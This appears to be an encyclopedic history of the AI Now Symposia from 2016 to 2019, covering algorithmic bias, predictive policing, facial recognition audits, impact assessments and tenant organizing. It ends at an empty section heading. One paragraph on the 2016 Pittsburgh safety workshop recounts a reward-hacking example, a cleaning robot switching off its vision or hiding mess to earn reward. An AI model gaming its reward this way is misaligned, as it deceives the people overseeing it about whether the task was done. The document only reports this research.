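# The AI Now Symposium, 2016–2019

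## The first symposium, held with the White House in July 2016

The AI Now Symposium was a free public evening event on the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). It took place on 7 July 2016, on 10 July 2017, in October 2018 and in October 2019. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker chaired all four. The 2017 symposium was at the MIT Media Lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the other three were at the Skirball Center at New York University (NYU).

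When the series began, both chairs worked for large technology companies that were building AI. Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research. Whittaker had founded Google's Open Research group and stayed at Google until 2019. Their employers also supported the first event, an evening about who holds power over AI. Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) lists Google Open Research and Microsoft Research as supporters, and Microsoft's *Recap* (2016) describes Crawford as having come to "represent Microsoft".

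According to the AI Now Institute, which Crawford and Whittaker founded at NYU in 2017, about 100 specialists spent the day of the 2016 symposium in a closed workshop, with primers on each topic to prepare them. They then joined an evening program that was open to the public. The program ran from 5:30 to 8, and public tickets had run out the day before, according to *Artificial Intelligence Now* (2016), a note to colleagues at the New York research organization Data & Society. The 2017 symposium kept the experts' workshop. After every symposium, the organizers published an AI Now Report with recommendations.

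### The White House initiative

The first symposium was also a government event, the last in a series. In early May 2016 Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, announced that the White House would co-host four public workshops on AI. Fortune's *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence* listed them: law in Seattle, social good in Washington, safety and control in Pittsburgh, and near-term social and economic effects in New York. Felten also announced an interagency group to follow the technology and promised a public report later in the year. That report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists five workshops: the original four plus a June session at Stanford University.

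The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy ran the workshops with universities and professional associations. The National Economic Council, which coordinates the president's economic policy, co-hosted the workshops in Seattle and New York.

The New York organizers focused the symposium on the next five to ten years. They first planned five themes but had dropped financial markets by July. NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium on implications* (2016) lists the remaining four: social inequality, labor, health and ethics.

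Carnegie Mellon University hosted the workshop on technical safety in Pittsburgh on 28 June. The speakers included Dario Amodei, first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision or cover the mess with something it cannot see through. Other problems in the paper include robots that break things while pursuing a goal, and robots that learn habits on a factory floor that are dangerous in an office.

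The subjects of the two workshops overlapped. Speakers in Seattle, Washington, D.C., and New York all raised fairness, and the National Science and Technology Council treated fairness and safety as related technical problems, since both require an engineer to give good evidence that a system will not do things nobody intended. But the division set AI Now's starting point, which was the institutions that use AI and the people affected by that use. The other workshop covered whether engineers could get a learning system to pursue the goal they meant.

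### Inequality, labor, healthcare and ethics

Latanya Sweeney, who directed the Data Privacy Lab at Harvard, presented a case of inequality. A reporter had searched for her name on Google and found it in an advertisement for arrest records, though she had never been arrested. She then ran a study and found that searches for first names common among black people were 25 percent more likely to bring up such an ad than searches for names associated with white people. Crawford and Calo (2016) later cited this figure in *Nature*.

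Inverse's *A.I. Policy Is Lagging Way Behind in America* recounts Sweeney's explanation that Google's software gave more weight to ads that people clicked on, and that people clicked on the arrest ads more often when they had searched for a black name. The software then showed those ads more often for such searches, without anyone at Google having to intend it.

Sweeney argued that society should agree on norms for AI and that elected officials should be in charge of them. "I want the people we elect controlling those norms, not the technology itself," GeekWire quoted her as telling the audience. She also argued that algorithms should be open to testing and inspection, perhaps with a warranty, just as physical products go through safety tests and magazine reviews. Her own story suggests that inspection is not much use without such norms. She had in effect inspected Google's system, found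 a problem and reported it to the company, which had no obligation to fix it and, by her account, chose not to.

The main speaker on healthcare was Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. DeepMind was working with Moorfields Eye Hospital, also in London, to train a program on a million digitized eye scans so that it could spot early signs of macular degeneration and diabetic damage to the retina. Suleyman stressed the checks on this work: an independent review panel, forums for patients and clinicians, and British data rules stricter than American ones. Sweeney replied, with some sarcasm, that DeepMind could move much faster in the United States, where "you just get the data". That was too sweeping, since federal privacy law does bind American hospitals and insurers. But she was right that Americans have no general control over data about themselves.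 If the safeguards Suleyman described depended on British law and the company's own choice, American patients could not count on them.

Lucy Suchman, who studies human-machine interaction at Lancaster University, doubted that some of this work should go to machines at all. She asked what grounds there were for believing that a robot could do the work of care, and suggested more inventive living arrangements for old people and better pay for caregivers. Sweeney wanted to get as much as possible from the technology, provided that policy caught up with it. Suchman was asking a prior question, which testing could not answer, because a care robot might pass every inspection and still be a poor substitute for a decently paid person.

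In the discussion of labor, Henry Siu of the University of British Columbia described the decline of "routine" occupations, in which people carry out a fixed set of tasks that rarely changes. He argued that these jobs were gone and would not come back. David Edelman, an adviser to the president on technology and economic policy, expected the losses to come gradually. Both men saw continuing education as the remedy.

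The discussion of ethics was mostly about power. Nicole Wong, Felten's predecessor at the White House, spoke of a "growing asymmetry in power" between those who use big data and those affected by its use. Roy Austin of the White House Domestic Policy Council thought AI could either improve policing or badly overreach, and asked who should have access to police data, and for how long. Crawford had asked the audience more broadly who benefits from these systems, who faces the risks, and "who gets to decide how these systems work".

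The officials present were more hopeful than the academics. Alicia Glen, New York City's deputy mayor for housing and urban development, said AI could be a tool for equity but could also discriminate, whether or not anyone intended it to. Felten praised the city's use of data analysis, citing algorithms that link people to affordable housing. He said government had a duty both to realize the benefits of AI and to deal with its risks, but neither he nor Glen proposed a law.

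### Furman on whether this time is different

In a speech titled "Is This Time Different?", Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, asked whether AI would reduce overall employment. Earlier machines had eliminated many jobs without doing so.

Furman's biggest worry was that "we do not have enough" AI. Robotics and AI had advanced over the previous decade, but he thought productivity growth would need much faster innovation. The National Science and Technology Council, which relied on his speech in its report, cited a study of robots in 17 countries. The study estimated that robots added 0.4 percentage points a year to economic growth between 1993 and 2007, just over a tenth of all growth in that period.

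The adviser then made the traditional argument against panic, that the historical record gives little reason to expect mass unemployment. Very few of the jobs of the 1700s still exist, yet over the long run about 95 percent of the people who wanted work have found it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama adviser warns that robots could worsen inequality* (2016), which reported the speech from the prepared text.

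The record does not show what happened to pay, and Furman argued that people may keep finding jobs only because "we are willing to do them for lower wages". He gave the example of grocery cashiers. When stores install self-service kiosks, cashiers can look for other jobs, but they compete with one another for work that requires similar skills, so employment recovers but wages fall.

Workers who lose a job also need time to find a new one, and some give up. AI could therefore reduce both the employment rate and labor force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), as other innovations had in recent decades. This is compatible with the 95 percent figure, which covers only people who want work. Because it leaves out people who stop looking, it can hold steady for decades while a growing number of adults do no paid work.

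Furman argued, roughly, that this time need not be different, and that last time was worse for some people than economists tend to admit. He thought the outcome depends on policy. He wanted education, training and help with job searches, and he rejected a universal basic income, a regular cash grant to everyone. Adopting one, he argued, would mean giving up on keeping people in work, when the problem is that they lack the skills for the new jobs or fail to find them. Replacing existing American programs with a grant would also make incomes less equal, he said, because those programs go mainly to the poorer half of the population and a grant would send much of the same money to people who do not need it.

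That last step holds only if the grant replaces existing programs and taxes stay about where they are. Furman acknowledged the point about taxes. BIEN, an international network on basic income, objected that he had not answered several arguments that Robin Chase and Martin Ford had made at a White House discussion two days earlier. The dispute was over how much tax Americans would accept and had little to do with AI. At a later conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia, Furman questioned forecasts that automation would replace half of all jobs, CIO reported.

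### The AI Now 2016 Report and the White House reports

The organizers wrote up the day in the AI Now 2016 Report, which is about 25 pages long. The report argued that AI systems shift power within the workplace as well as replace workers, a point Furman had not made. For example, if software assigns shifts and rates staff, and the law treats the company behind it as a technology supplier rather than an employer, the people it manages may lose the protections that employees have, a problem that retraining does not solve.

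Boing Boing reprinted long passages of the report, including several other recommendations. Training an AI system takes large amounts of data and computing power, which only a handful of companies could afford, so the report called for investment in shared infrastructure and access to data. It also called for research into ways for people to contest machine decisions about them, since no standard process existed and many people did not know that a machine was involved. It recommended that people affected by a system help design it, and that the field recruit more widely by gender and discipline.

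The report's most specific proposal was for Congress to clarify or amend two American laws so that independent audits of computer systems would plainly be legal. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is aimed at hacking, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act could both make researchers liable for "unauthorized" interactions with computer systems, even systems that anyone can reach on the internet. A researcher who tests how a website treats different names, much as Sweeney did, might need permission from the company under examination.

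The National Science and Technology Council published a report in October 2016 with 23 recommendations, which included some of the New York agenda. The report recommends that federal agencies using AI for consequential decisions about individuals take "extra care" over fairness and test whether the systems work. Agencies whose grants pay for such systems in states and cities should review the grant terms to ensure that the products are transparent enough and come with evidence that they are fair. Other recommendations cover teaching ethics to computer science students and making the workforce more diverse. Both reports cite the finding that women made up 13.7 percent of those at a leading AI research conference in 2015.

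The Council left other parts out of its recommendations. It described audits with approval, including the method of feeding a system invented cases and observing the results, but its recommendations on fairness leave the two laws unchanged and give the person affected no means of appeal. An agency can also satisfy the call for "extra care" without stopping anything. Most respondents to the White House's request for public comment had also thought broad regulation of AI inadvisable at that stage.

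The Council had asked for a further study of automation and jobs by the end of the year, and the Executive Office of the President produced it with a team that included Furman's council. The White House released the report on 20 December 2016 (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *AI, Automation and the U.S. Economy*, 2017), a month before the administration left office. The White House did not host any later symposium.

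### The near term and the long term

The five-to-ten-year frame was partly a scheduling decision and partly a view about which problems deserved attention. Crawford defended it in *Nature* in October 2016 with Ryan Calo, a University of Washington law professor who had also helped organize the White House workshops. They argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms, and that there was no agreed way to measure those systems' lasting effects on people. The same month, Baum (2016) quoted Crawford as calling the subject of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "a distraction from the very real problems" of existing AI.

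Crawford and Calo found three common responses to the ethics of AI, all useful but insufficient. Companies launch a product, then comply with rules and respond to complaints as they come up, which is fast but reactive. Designers consult the likely users and build their values into the product, but generally assume it will be built. Philosophers and commentators propose thought experiments, such as the driverless car that has to choose whom to kill, but these don't help a city decide between driverless cars and better buses. Crawford and Calo saw a need for "social-systems analysis", which would study a system's effects on everyone it touches, from conception through to regulation, and include the option of not building it.

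One of Crawford and Calo's examples was a Chicago list of people whom an algorithm judged likely to be involved in a shooting. A study had found that being on the list made police attention more likely and did not reduce crime. Cases like this are a strong argument for studying deployed systems but weaker evidence for the claim about distraction. Crawford and Calo did not show that work on distant risks had taken money or people away from work on present ones, and the White House, at least, was hardly distracted. The National Science and Technology Council had concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified.

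The Council's view relied on a forecast that machines were very unlikely to match broad human intelligence within 20 years. Half that time has passed, and few people in the field would still make the forecast so confidently.

Others thought the dispute itself was a mistake. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed that they work together. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a short comment that cites the AI Now 2016 Report, argued that people concerned with the long term should care about present policy because the rules, research habits and alliances that form now could shape what is possible later. They added that people concerned with the present could draw on the other side's experience in forecasting and contingency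 planning. Both sides could accept these arguments without changing their minds about which risk is greater. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a later paper by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, went further and argued that the near/long-term distinction does not describe the real differences among researchers very well.

A case in Crawford and Calo's own article supports the reply. A program for predicting complications from pneumonia worked well on most patients but advised doctors to send people with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always moved such patients straight to intensive care, so they seldom appeared in the records as needing further care, and the program learned that they were safe. Crawford and Calo were right that the case shows why someone has to study the hospital's rules along with its data. But nine days before the symposium,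 the engineers in Pittsburgh had already discussed this kind of failure, in which a system learns under one set of conditions and fails when those conditions change.

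## From bias to accountability: the symposia of 2017 and 2018

The second AI Now Symposium took place on 10 July 2017 at the MIT Media Lab. Some later accounts wrongly date it to November 2017, when the AI Now Institute opened. The White House was no longer a partner, and the funding came from new sources, which the AI Now Institute (2017) lists as the AI Ethics and Governance Fund, the MacArthur Foundation and the Media Lab.

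The fund belonged to a joint initiative of the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. According to Knight Foundation's *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (2022), the initiative had raised $26 million by 2017 from Luminate, Reid Hoffman, the Hewlett Foundation and Knight. Google and Microsoft were no longer named as supporters, but some of the new money still came from technology fortunes. Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn, and Luminate grew out of the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar.

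*AINow Symposium Recap* (Vecchione, 2017), written for Microsoft's blog, describes the closed daytime workshop, where specialists gave short "flash talks" on bias, labor, rights and ethics. The organizers had asked each guest to come prepared to say what this community most needed to address in the next 12 months.

*AI Now Initiative Symposium on July 10th, 2017* (Wright, 2017) lists three panels for the public evening: "Bias Traps in AI", "Governance Gaps Under Trump" and "Rights and Liberties in an Automated World". The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the anthropologist Genevieve Bell spoke on the third panel. Recordings of five-minute talks by the sociologist Karen Levy, the robot ethicist Kate Darling and the artist Trevor Paglen probably come from the workshop, since its flash talks were the same length. Nicole Wong, who was on the 2016 program, took part again. Terrell McSweeny of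 the Federal Trade Commission and Vanita Gupta, formerly of the Justice Department, also spoke during the day.

### The year in review, 2017

Crawford and Whittaker opened the evening with a survey of the past year, a format they kept for the next two symposia. They began with bias (Crawford and Whittaker, 2017, *AI Now 2017 Symposium*). Researchers had found that language-processing models associated "woman" with "nurse" and "man" with "doctor". Such models learn what a word means from the words that appear near it in large collections of text, so they also pick up any stereotypes in the text.

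Crawford and Whittaker doubted that anyone could make data neutral just by cleaning it, and later research supported them. In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that two popular methods of removing gender bias from word embeddings, which represent words as numbers, mostly hid it. Stereotyped words were no longer close to "he" or "she", but they still clustered together.

The next example was a paper by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, who claimed that a program could tell from a headshot, with 90 percent accuracy, whether someone was a convicted criminal. Crawford and Whittaker mainly attacked Wu and Zhang's defense that machine learning is neutral. A simpler objection is that the convicts' pictures came from the police and the others from the internet, so the program may have learned to tell one kind of photograph from another.

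Even if the program really were 90 percent accurate, it would not be much use. Suppose that 1 person in 100 has a conviction and that the program correctly classifies 90 percent of people with convictions and 90 percent of people without. Among 10,000 people, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 with convictions and wrongly flag 990 of the other 9,900. About 11 out of every 12 people it flagged would have no conviction.

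The talk also covered management by software. Uber was using its data on drivers and ideas from behavioral economics to "nudge" them into working longer hours. Crawford and Whittaker saw this as an example of the power a company gains when it can observe each worker individually.

### What the Chicago study found

Crawford and Whittaker's main example of harm was Chicago's "heat list", the predictive policing program that Crawford had also discussed in *Nature*. They used it to illustrate automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's decision because they think it is more objective than their own. They said that RAND, a research organization, had found the list "completely ineffective at reducing violent crime". They added that the list had led to more harassment and arrests of the people on it, and that the police had made it part of their work even though it was ineffective.

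Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, had evaluated the first version of the list, which the Chicago police issued in March 2013 with 426 names. A simple model counted how often a person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a person. It therefore estimated a person's risk of being killed, not their risk of killing someone. The police would not choose names at random for an experiment, so the researchers compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it.

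The talk was nearly right about crime. Homicides in Chicago were already falling, and the list had no detectable effect on the trend. People on it were about as likely to become victims as people in the comparison group. But Saunders and colleagues could not tell whether the idea was bad or the police had hardly tried it, because district commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names.

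The talk went further than the evidence on police attention. People on the list were 39 percent more likely to have some interaction with the police, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference in their overall chance of arrest. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, a figure based on nine people from the list and five from the matched group. The researchers did not measure harassment.

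The RAND study gives the least support to the claim about automation bias. The RAND team watched 48 presentations at police management meetings, and in more than two-thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. This looks more like indifference than misplaced trust. But the police told the researchers that they searched the list for suspects after a shooting. Using a list of likely victims to find offenders is closer to what Crawford and Whittaker feared. Crawford's summary of the study in *Nature* nine months earlier had been more careful.

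The program later grew far beyond the pilot. By 2016, more than 280,000 Chicagoans had scores high enough to draw the department's attention, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*. The RAND results do not cover those later versions. The police had dropped the program by early 2020.

### Washington withdraws and an institute opens

Crawford and Whittaker told the audience that the White House's work on AI had stalled. PBS's *Can Government Keep Up with Artificial Intelligence?* (2017) supports most of this. No serving White House officials attended, and the posts of science office director and chief technology officer were vacant. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin did not expect AI to have large effects on jobs for 50 to 100 years. But the administration had renewed the interagency group on AI, and Wong thought it was too early to judge. In February 2019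 President Trump signed an executive order on AI, though it focused mainly on American leadership in the technology.

With Washington less interested, the organizers announced their own research institute in New York at the end of the talk. It would study four subjects: bias and inclusion, labor and automation, infrastructure and safety, and rights and liberties. Its first partner was the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which defends constitutional rights, largely in court. The institute opened at NYU that November.

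In a talk that evening, later published by the ACLU of Tennessee, an ACLU speaker warned that if people worry only about the mistakes surveillance systems make, they will see more accurate surveillance as the solution. The speaker was at least as worried about a system that tracked everyone's public movements correctly, and called the Bill of Rights "an anti-efficiency manifesto" because it was designed to make state power harder to use. Most of the bias research that Crawford and Whittaker had praised does not address the dangers of accurate surveillance.

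The *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), which followed on 18 October, recommended that public agencies in areas such as criminal justice, healthcare and welfare stop using "black box" systems. At a minimum, it said, such systems should be open to public auditing, testing and review. The Chicago list shows why secrecy matters as well as complexity. Its first version used only two counts of past arrests, a formula that a person on the list could easily have understood but had no standard way to see or contest.

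### The 2018 symposium

The third symposium, on 16 October 2018, returned to NYU's Skirball Center, and more than 1,000 people registered. Columbia University's event notice, *AI Now 2018 Symposium* (2018), describes "a shift in urgency and tactics" as academics, advocates and technology workers organized. The panels covered facial recognition, then inequality and austerity, then research and labor organizing.

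Several speakers had produced the evidence under discussion. Timnit Gebru had co-written a study of software that analyzes faces, and Nicole Ozer had led an ACLU test of Amazon's facial recognition service. The study and the test were both subjects for the first panel. Virginia Eubanks, whose book *Automating Inequality* is about automated systems and the poor, and Philip Alston, the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, both worked on the second panel's subject. Lucy Suchman, who had raised doubts about care robots in 2016, sat on the final panel. Sherrilyn Ifill, president of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, and Vincent Southerland, who ran NYU's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law, also spoke.

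The writer Astra Taylor discussed "fauxtomation", Taylor's word for systems that seem automatic but depend on poorly paid or unpaid people. One example is a website that makes visitors label photographs for an AI company by clicking on them before it lets them in.

In *Ethics, Organizing, and Accountability*, Crawford and Whittaker gave employees a prominent place in their review of the year. In March 2018, news broke that Google was building AI for Project Maven, the Defense Department's drone surveillance program. The two chairs said this began an unprecedented wave of organizing among technology workers. In June, after the Trump administration started separating immigrant families, employees of Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce asked their companies to end contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

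The protests at Google had already had some effect. In June 2018 the company decided not to renew its Maven contract, and within days it published AI principles that ruled out weapons. Crawford and Whittaker mentioned the principles only as part of the fashion for ethics codes, but the timing suggests this code resulted partly from organizing.

### Bias tools and ethics codes

The talk's central argument was that the debate on bias had split into two camps, neither of which could hold anyone responsible. One camp wanted technical fixes. IBM, Facebook and Microsoft had released tools that test whether a system meets a mathematical definition of fairness, such as making as many mistakes about men as about women, and that help engineers adjust it. Crawford and Whittaker called such work necessary but not sufficient. These tools do not assess a system's purpose, and some systems may be unfair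 to use however accurate they are.

The other camp relied on ethics codes. Crawford and Whittaker borrowed Suchman's objection that these codes lack democratic or public accountability, and cited a study in which exposure to a code did not commonly change what software engineers do. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the study only compared how 168 students and professional developers responded to invented dilemmas, depending on whether they had seen a code of ethics. It provides little evidence about a code that a company writes into its contracts and promotions.

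Google's principles are better evidence. In February 2025 the company removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Nobody outside Google could prevent this, because the company had made the pledge only to itself.

### Two tests of face software

Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had published their study *Gender Shades* in February 2018. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labeled each by skin tone and sex, and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The products only had to classify each face as male or female. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8 percent, while error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8 percent at Microsoft to 34.7 percent at IBM. An average over all the faces would have hidden most of this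 gap.

When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test later that year, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5 percent and IBM's to about 17 percent. This counts somewhat against Crawford and Whittaker, since a published audit had brought improvements without a law or a lawsuit. But the audit seems to have put pressure only on the companies it named. Amazon's software, which they tested for the first time, misclassified about 31 percent of darker-skinned women. Greater accuracy in classifying people's sex also does not settle whether the police should use face software.

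In July 2018 the ACLU tested Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, by comparing photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) gives the error rate as nearly 40 percent for non-white members and 5 percent for white ones. The 40 percent figure cannot be right, because non-white members made up about a fifth of the 535, or roughly 107 people, and 40 percent of them would be about 43, more than the total number of false matches.

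The ACLU had found that people of color accounted for nearly 40 percent of the false matches. That works out to an error rate of about 10 percent for members of color and 4 percent for white members.

Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. Rekognition gives each pair of faces a confidence score, and the user decides how high the score must be to count as a match. The ACLU had left this threshold at the default of 80 percent, while Amazon recommended 99 percent for police work. Amazon said it had run a similar test against more than 850,000 faces at 99 percent and found no false matches.

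If so, the software could have done much better than the ACLU's result suggests. But Amazon had chosen the default, and customers did not have to follow its recommendation. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of the service's first police customers, told reporters in early 2019 that it did not set a threshold. The fact that customers could ignore an available technical fix supports the talk's argument better than the false matches do.

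### Suing over benefit cuts

"Accountability rarely works without liability at the back end," Crawford and Whittaker said. As an example, they cited a group of lawyers who had met at AI Now's Litigating Algorithms workshop. One of them, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, spoke at the symposium about suing over benefit cuts.

In 2016 Arkansas had started using an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health program for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgment. Some people lost many hours of care a week although their health had not improved, and De Liban's clients sued. The lawsuit revealed errors, including one in how the software handled cerebral palsy. In May 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the algorithm.

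The case achieved what no ethics code had, but the judge ruled only that the state had failed to give proper public notice before it changed the rules, and did not decide whether the algorithm was fair. The ruling left Arkansas free to adopt another assessment system with better notice, which it did. Lawsuits also come after people have already gone without care.

### Algorithmic impact assessment

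AI Now proposed acting earlier through algorithmic impact assessments, which are public reviews of automated decision systems before government agencies use them. The institute had published a framework in April 2018, modeled on environmental impact review. An agency would first publish its definition of an automated decision system and a list of the systems it had or wanted. A narrow definition could leave out a simple scoring formula that decides who gets home care.

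The agency would next assess each system, asking whom it might harm and how to prevent that. It would also explain how outside researchers could examine the system, at the start and once it was in use. The agency would publish all this for public comment before buying anything. Those who found the assessment inadequate could challenge it, first with the agency and then before an oversight body or a court. The agency would repeat the assessment at regular intervals.

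In Arkansas, such a process would have given patients and their lawyers a chance to find the errors before anyone lost care. One weakness, shared with environmental review in the United States, is that it requires agencies to study the harm they may cause but does not forbid them to cause it.

Governments adopted the term "algorithmic impact assessment" more readily than the whole procedure. Canada has required federal departments to complete one since 2019. Officials fill in a questionnaire that sorts the system into one of four impact levels, with stricter duties at the higher levels, and publish the result. They do not have to invite public comment first, and the people affected have no special right to challenge the assessment.

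Members of the US Congress introduced an Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019 that would have required companies to carry out impact assessments. They later reintroduced it several times, but it did not pass. In 2024 the Biden administration ordered federal agencies to assess AI that affected people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced the order in April 2025 but kept impact assessments for "high-impact" uses and gave agencies a year to comply. Agencies still largely review themselves, and their officials can grant waivers.

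### New York City's task force

Crawford and Whittaker also counted New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force among the year's breakthroughs. The city council first considered a bill requiring agencies to publish the source code of their systems. The version it passed in December 2017 instead created a task force to recommend rules. Mayor Bill de Blasio announced its members, including Whittaker, in May 2018.

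The task force had no power to make agencies disclose anything, and the city never gave it a full list of the systems in use. In the spring of 2019, some members complained publicly that they could not recommend rules for systems they were not allowed to know about. Its final report, released in November 2019, offered general principles but did not identify the city's systems. AI Now published a critical "shadow report" the following month.

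De Blasio created a post to oversee the city's algorithms, but his successor, Eric Adams, moved its work into a new technology office in 2022. A local law passed the same year requires agencies to report annually on the algorithmic tools they use. The law gave New Yorkers a partial version of the list the task force had wanted, but not the outside review or the right of challenge in AI Now's framework.

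## Organizers take the stage: the symposium of October 2019

The fourth symposium, "The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI", took place on 2 October 2019 at the Skirball Center. TechCrunch reported an audience of 800 and a waiting list. The speakers in 2016 had included White House advisers and a co-founder of DeepMind, but in 2019 no government official or company representative sat on any of the four panels. The panelists were organizers, lawyers, academics and two tenants from Brooklyn.

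### The year in review, 2019

Crawford and Whittaker's opening talk, published in the AI Now Institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019), had five themes: facial and affect recognition, the move from "AI bias" to justice, surveillance in cities and at borders, labor organizing, and AI's impact on the climate. Affect recognition is software that purportedly reads people's emotions from their faces. For each theme, the two chairs described a harm and the people resisting it. In May 2019, for example, San Francisco had become the first American city to ban its departments, including the police, from using facial recognition, and two more cities had followed.

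In 2018 Crawford and Whittaker had argued that neither bias tools nor ethics codes could hold anyone responsible. Now they argued that facial recognition would harm people unequally even if it never made a mistake, because the police do not watch everyone equally. If two neighborhoods each had 100 residents wanted for minor offenses, and police cameras covered 80 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second, perfect software would lead the police to about 80 people in the first and 20 in the second. Crawford had written in *Nature* that such tools are "dangerous when they fail and harmful when they work".

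This is a good argument against treating accuracy as the goal, but it does not justify a ban by itself, because the city could spread its cameras evenly. Even then, as the ACLU speaker had argued in 2017, tracking everyone correctly would also be dangerous.

For its climate theme, the talk relied heavily on one number. It cited research by Emma Strubell of the University of Massachusetts Amherst as showing that creating a single language model can emit as much as 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide. Strubell and two colleagues had published an estimate of 626,155 pounds, but it was for neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs for a model to find the best one. They estimated that training one large model of the same type without the search emitted 192 pounds, and that training BERT, a widely used language model, emitted about 1,400.

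The estimate for the search was also much too high. Strubell and colleagues had based it on a published description of a Google project. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported that the project had tested its designs on a small stand-in task and used more efficient equipment than Strubell's team had assumed. They put its emissions at 3.2 metric tons, or about 7,000 pounds, which made the earlier estimate roughly 88 times too high. But they also estimated that an ordinary training run for GPT-3, which OpenAI released within a year of the talk, in 2020, had emitted 552 metric tons. That is about 1.2 million pounds, twice the figure given in the talk.

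Varoon Mathur and Genevieve Fried, technology fellows at the institute, presented a circular timeline of the year. They put grassroots campaigns and worker organizing at the center, and the publications and other events that responded to them in the outer rings. Bars showed how much each event had featured in Google searches. The layout implies that campaigns came first and that research and legislation followed. The cases on the panels can test that sequence, but the search data cannot, because they measure attention rather than influence.

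### Policing and borders

Marisa Franco directed Mijente, a Latino organizing group. According to the Pratt School of Information's *Event Review*, she told the first panel that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) depends on local police and technology companies to meet its arrest and deportation goals. Mijente had therefore targeted Amazon and the data-analysis company Palantir in its #NoTechForICE campaign. More than 2,000 students had pledged not to work with Palantir, but the company kept its ICE contracts. In April 2025, ICE agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million more for ImmigrationOS, a system for selecting people to deport and tracking their cases.

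Amazon also owned Ring, which makes doorbell cameras and had agreements with more than 400 police departments. Officers had to ask owners for footage through Ring's portal, and the owners could refuse, contrary to the talk's claim that police could use the videos whenever they wanted. Ring withdrew the request tool in January 2024 and introduced a similar one in 2025.

Ruha Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton, discussed software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. She argued that such systems do what police departments want, which is to make racially targeted policing look neutral, and so are not flawed at all.

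Kristian Lum of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group had studied a feedback loop in predictive policing that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. In 2016, Lum and William Isaac ran a predictive policing program on drug arrest records from Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city, but the program would have sent officers mainly to poorer, less white neighborhoods where they had already made many arrests. New arrests there would have reinforced the next forecast. This feedback loop is better evidence against the software than a claim about motives, which is much harder to prove.

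Some cities have since given up such programs. Los Angeles dropped PredPol, one of the best known, in April 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing two months later.

### The Brooklyn tenants

Tranae Moran and Fabian Rogers lived at Atlantic Plaza Towers, a development of about 700 rent-stabilized apartments in Brownsville, Brooklyn. Their landlord, Robert Nelson, wanted to install a facial recognition entry system, which required him to apply to the state housing agency because the apartments were rent-stabilized. On 1 May 2019 more than 130 tenants filed an opposition, according to Legal Services NYC's *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord's Application* (2019). The tenants rejected Nelson's argument that a face scan was the same as a photograph, and objected that he would have complete control over their data. Mona Patel, one of their lawyers, joined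 Moran and Rogers on the panel.

In November 2019 Nelson came unexpectedly to a town hall meeting and told the tenants he had dropped the plan, as Gothamist reported in *Brooklyn landlord does about face facial recognition plan*. No court or agency had ruled against the plan. In 2023 Gizmodo described how the tenants' association had worn the landlord down with an online campaign against his reputation.

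That left other tenants without a precedent. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) reports that two more housing complexes in New York gave up similar plans after tenants organized. But facial recognition has spread in expensive buildings, where landlords advertise it as a convenience. Future residents of a new tower cannot organize before they move in, and the landlord may not need the state's permission.

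The tenants' work informed a federal bill to keep the technology out of public housing, but the bill did not pass. A New York City bill to ban it in residential buildings had 27 sponsors, a majority of the 51-member council, but lapsed at the end of 2025. Its sponsor reintroduced it in January 2026, and intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 428* (2026) lists it as held over in committee.

### Michigan's fraud system

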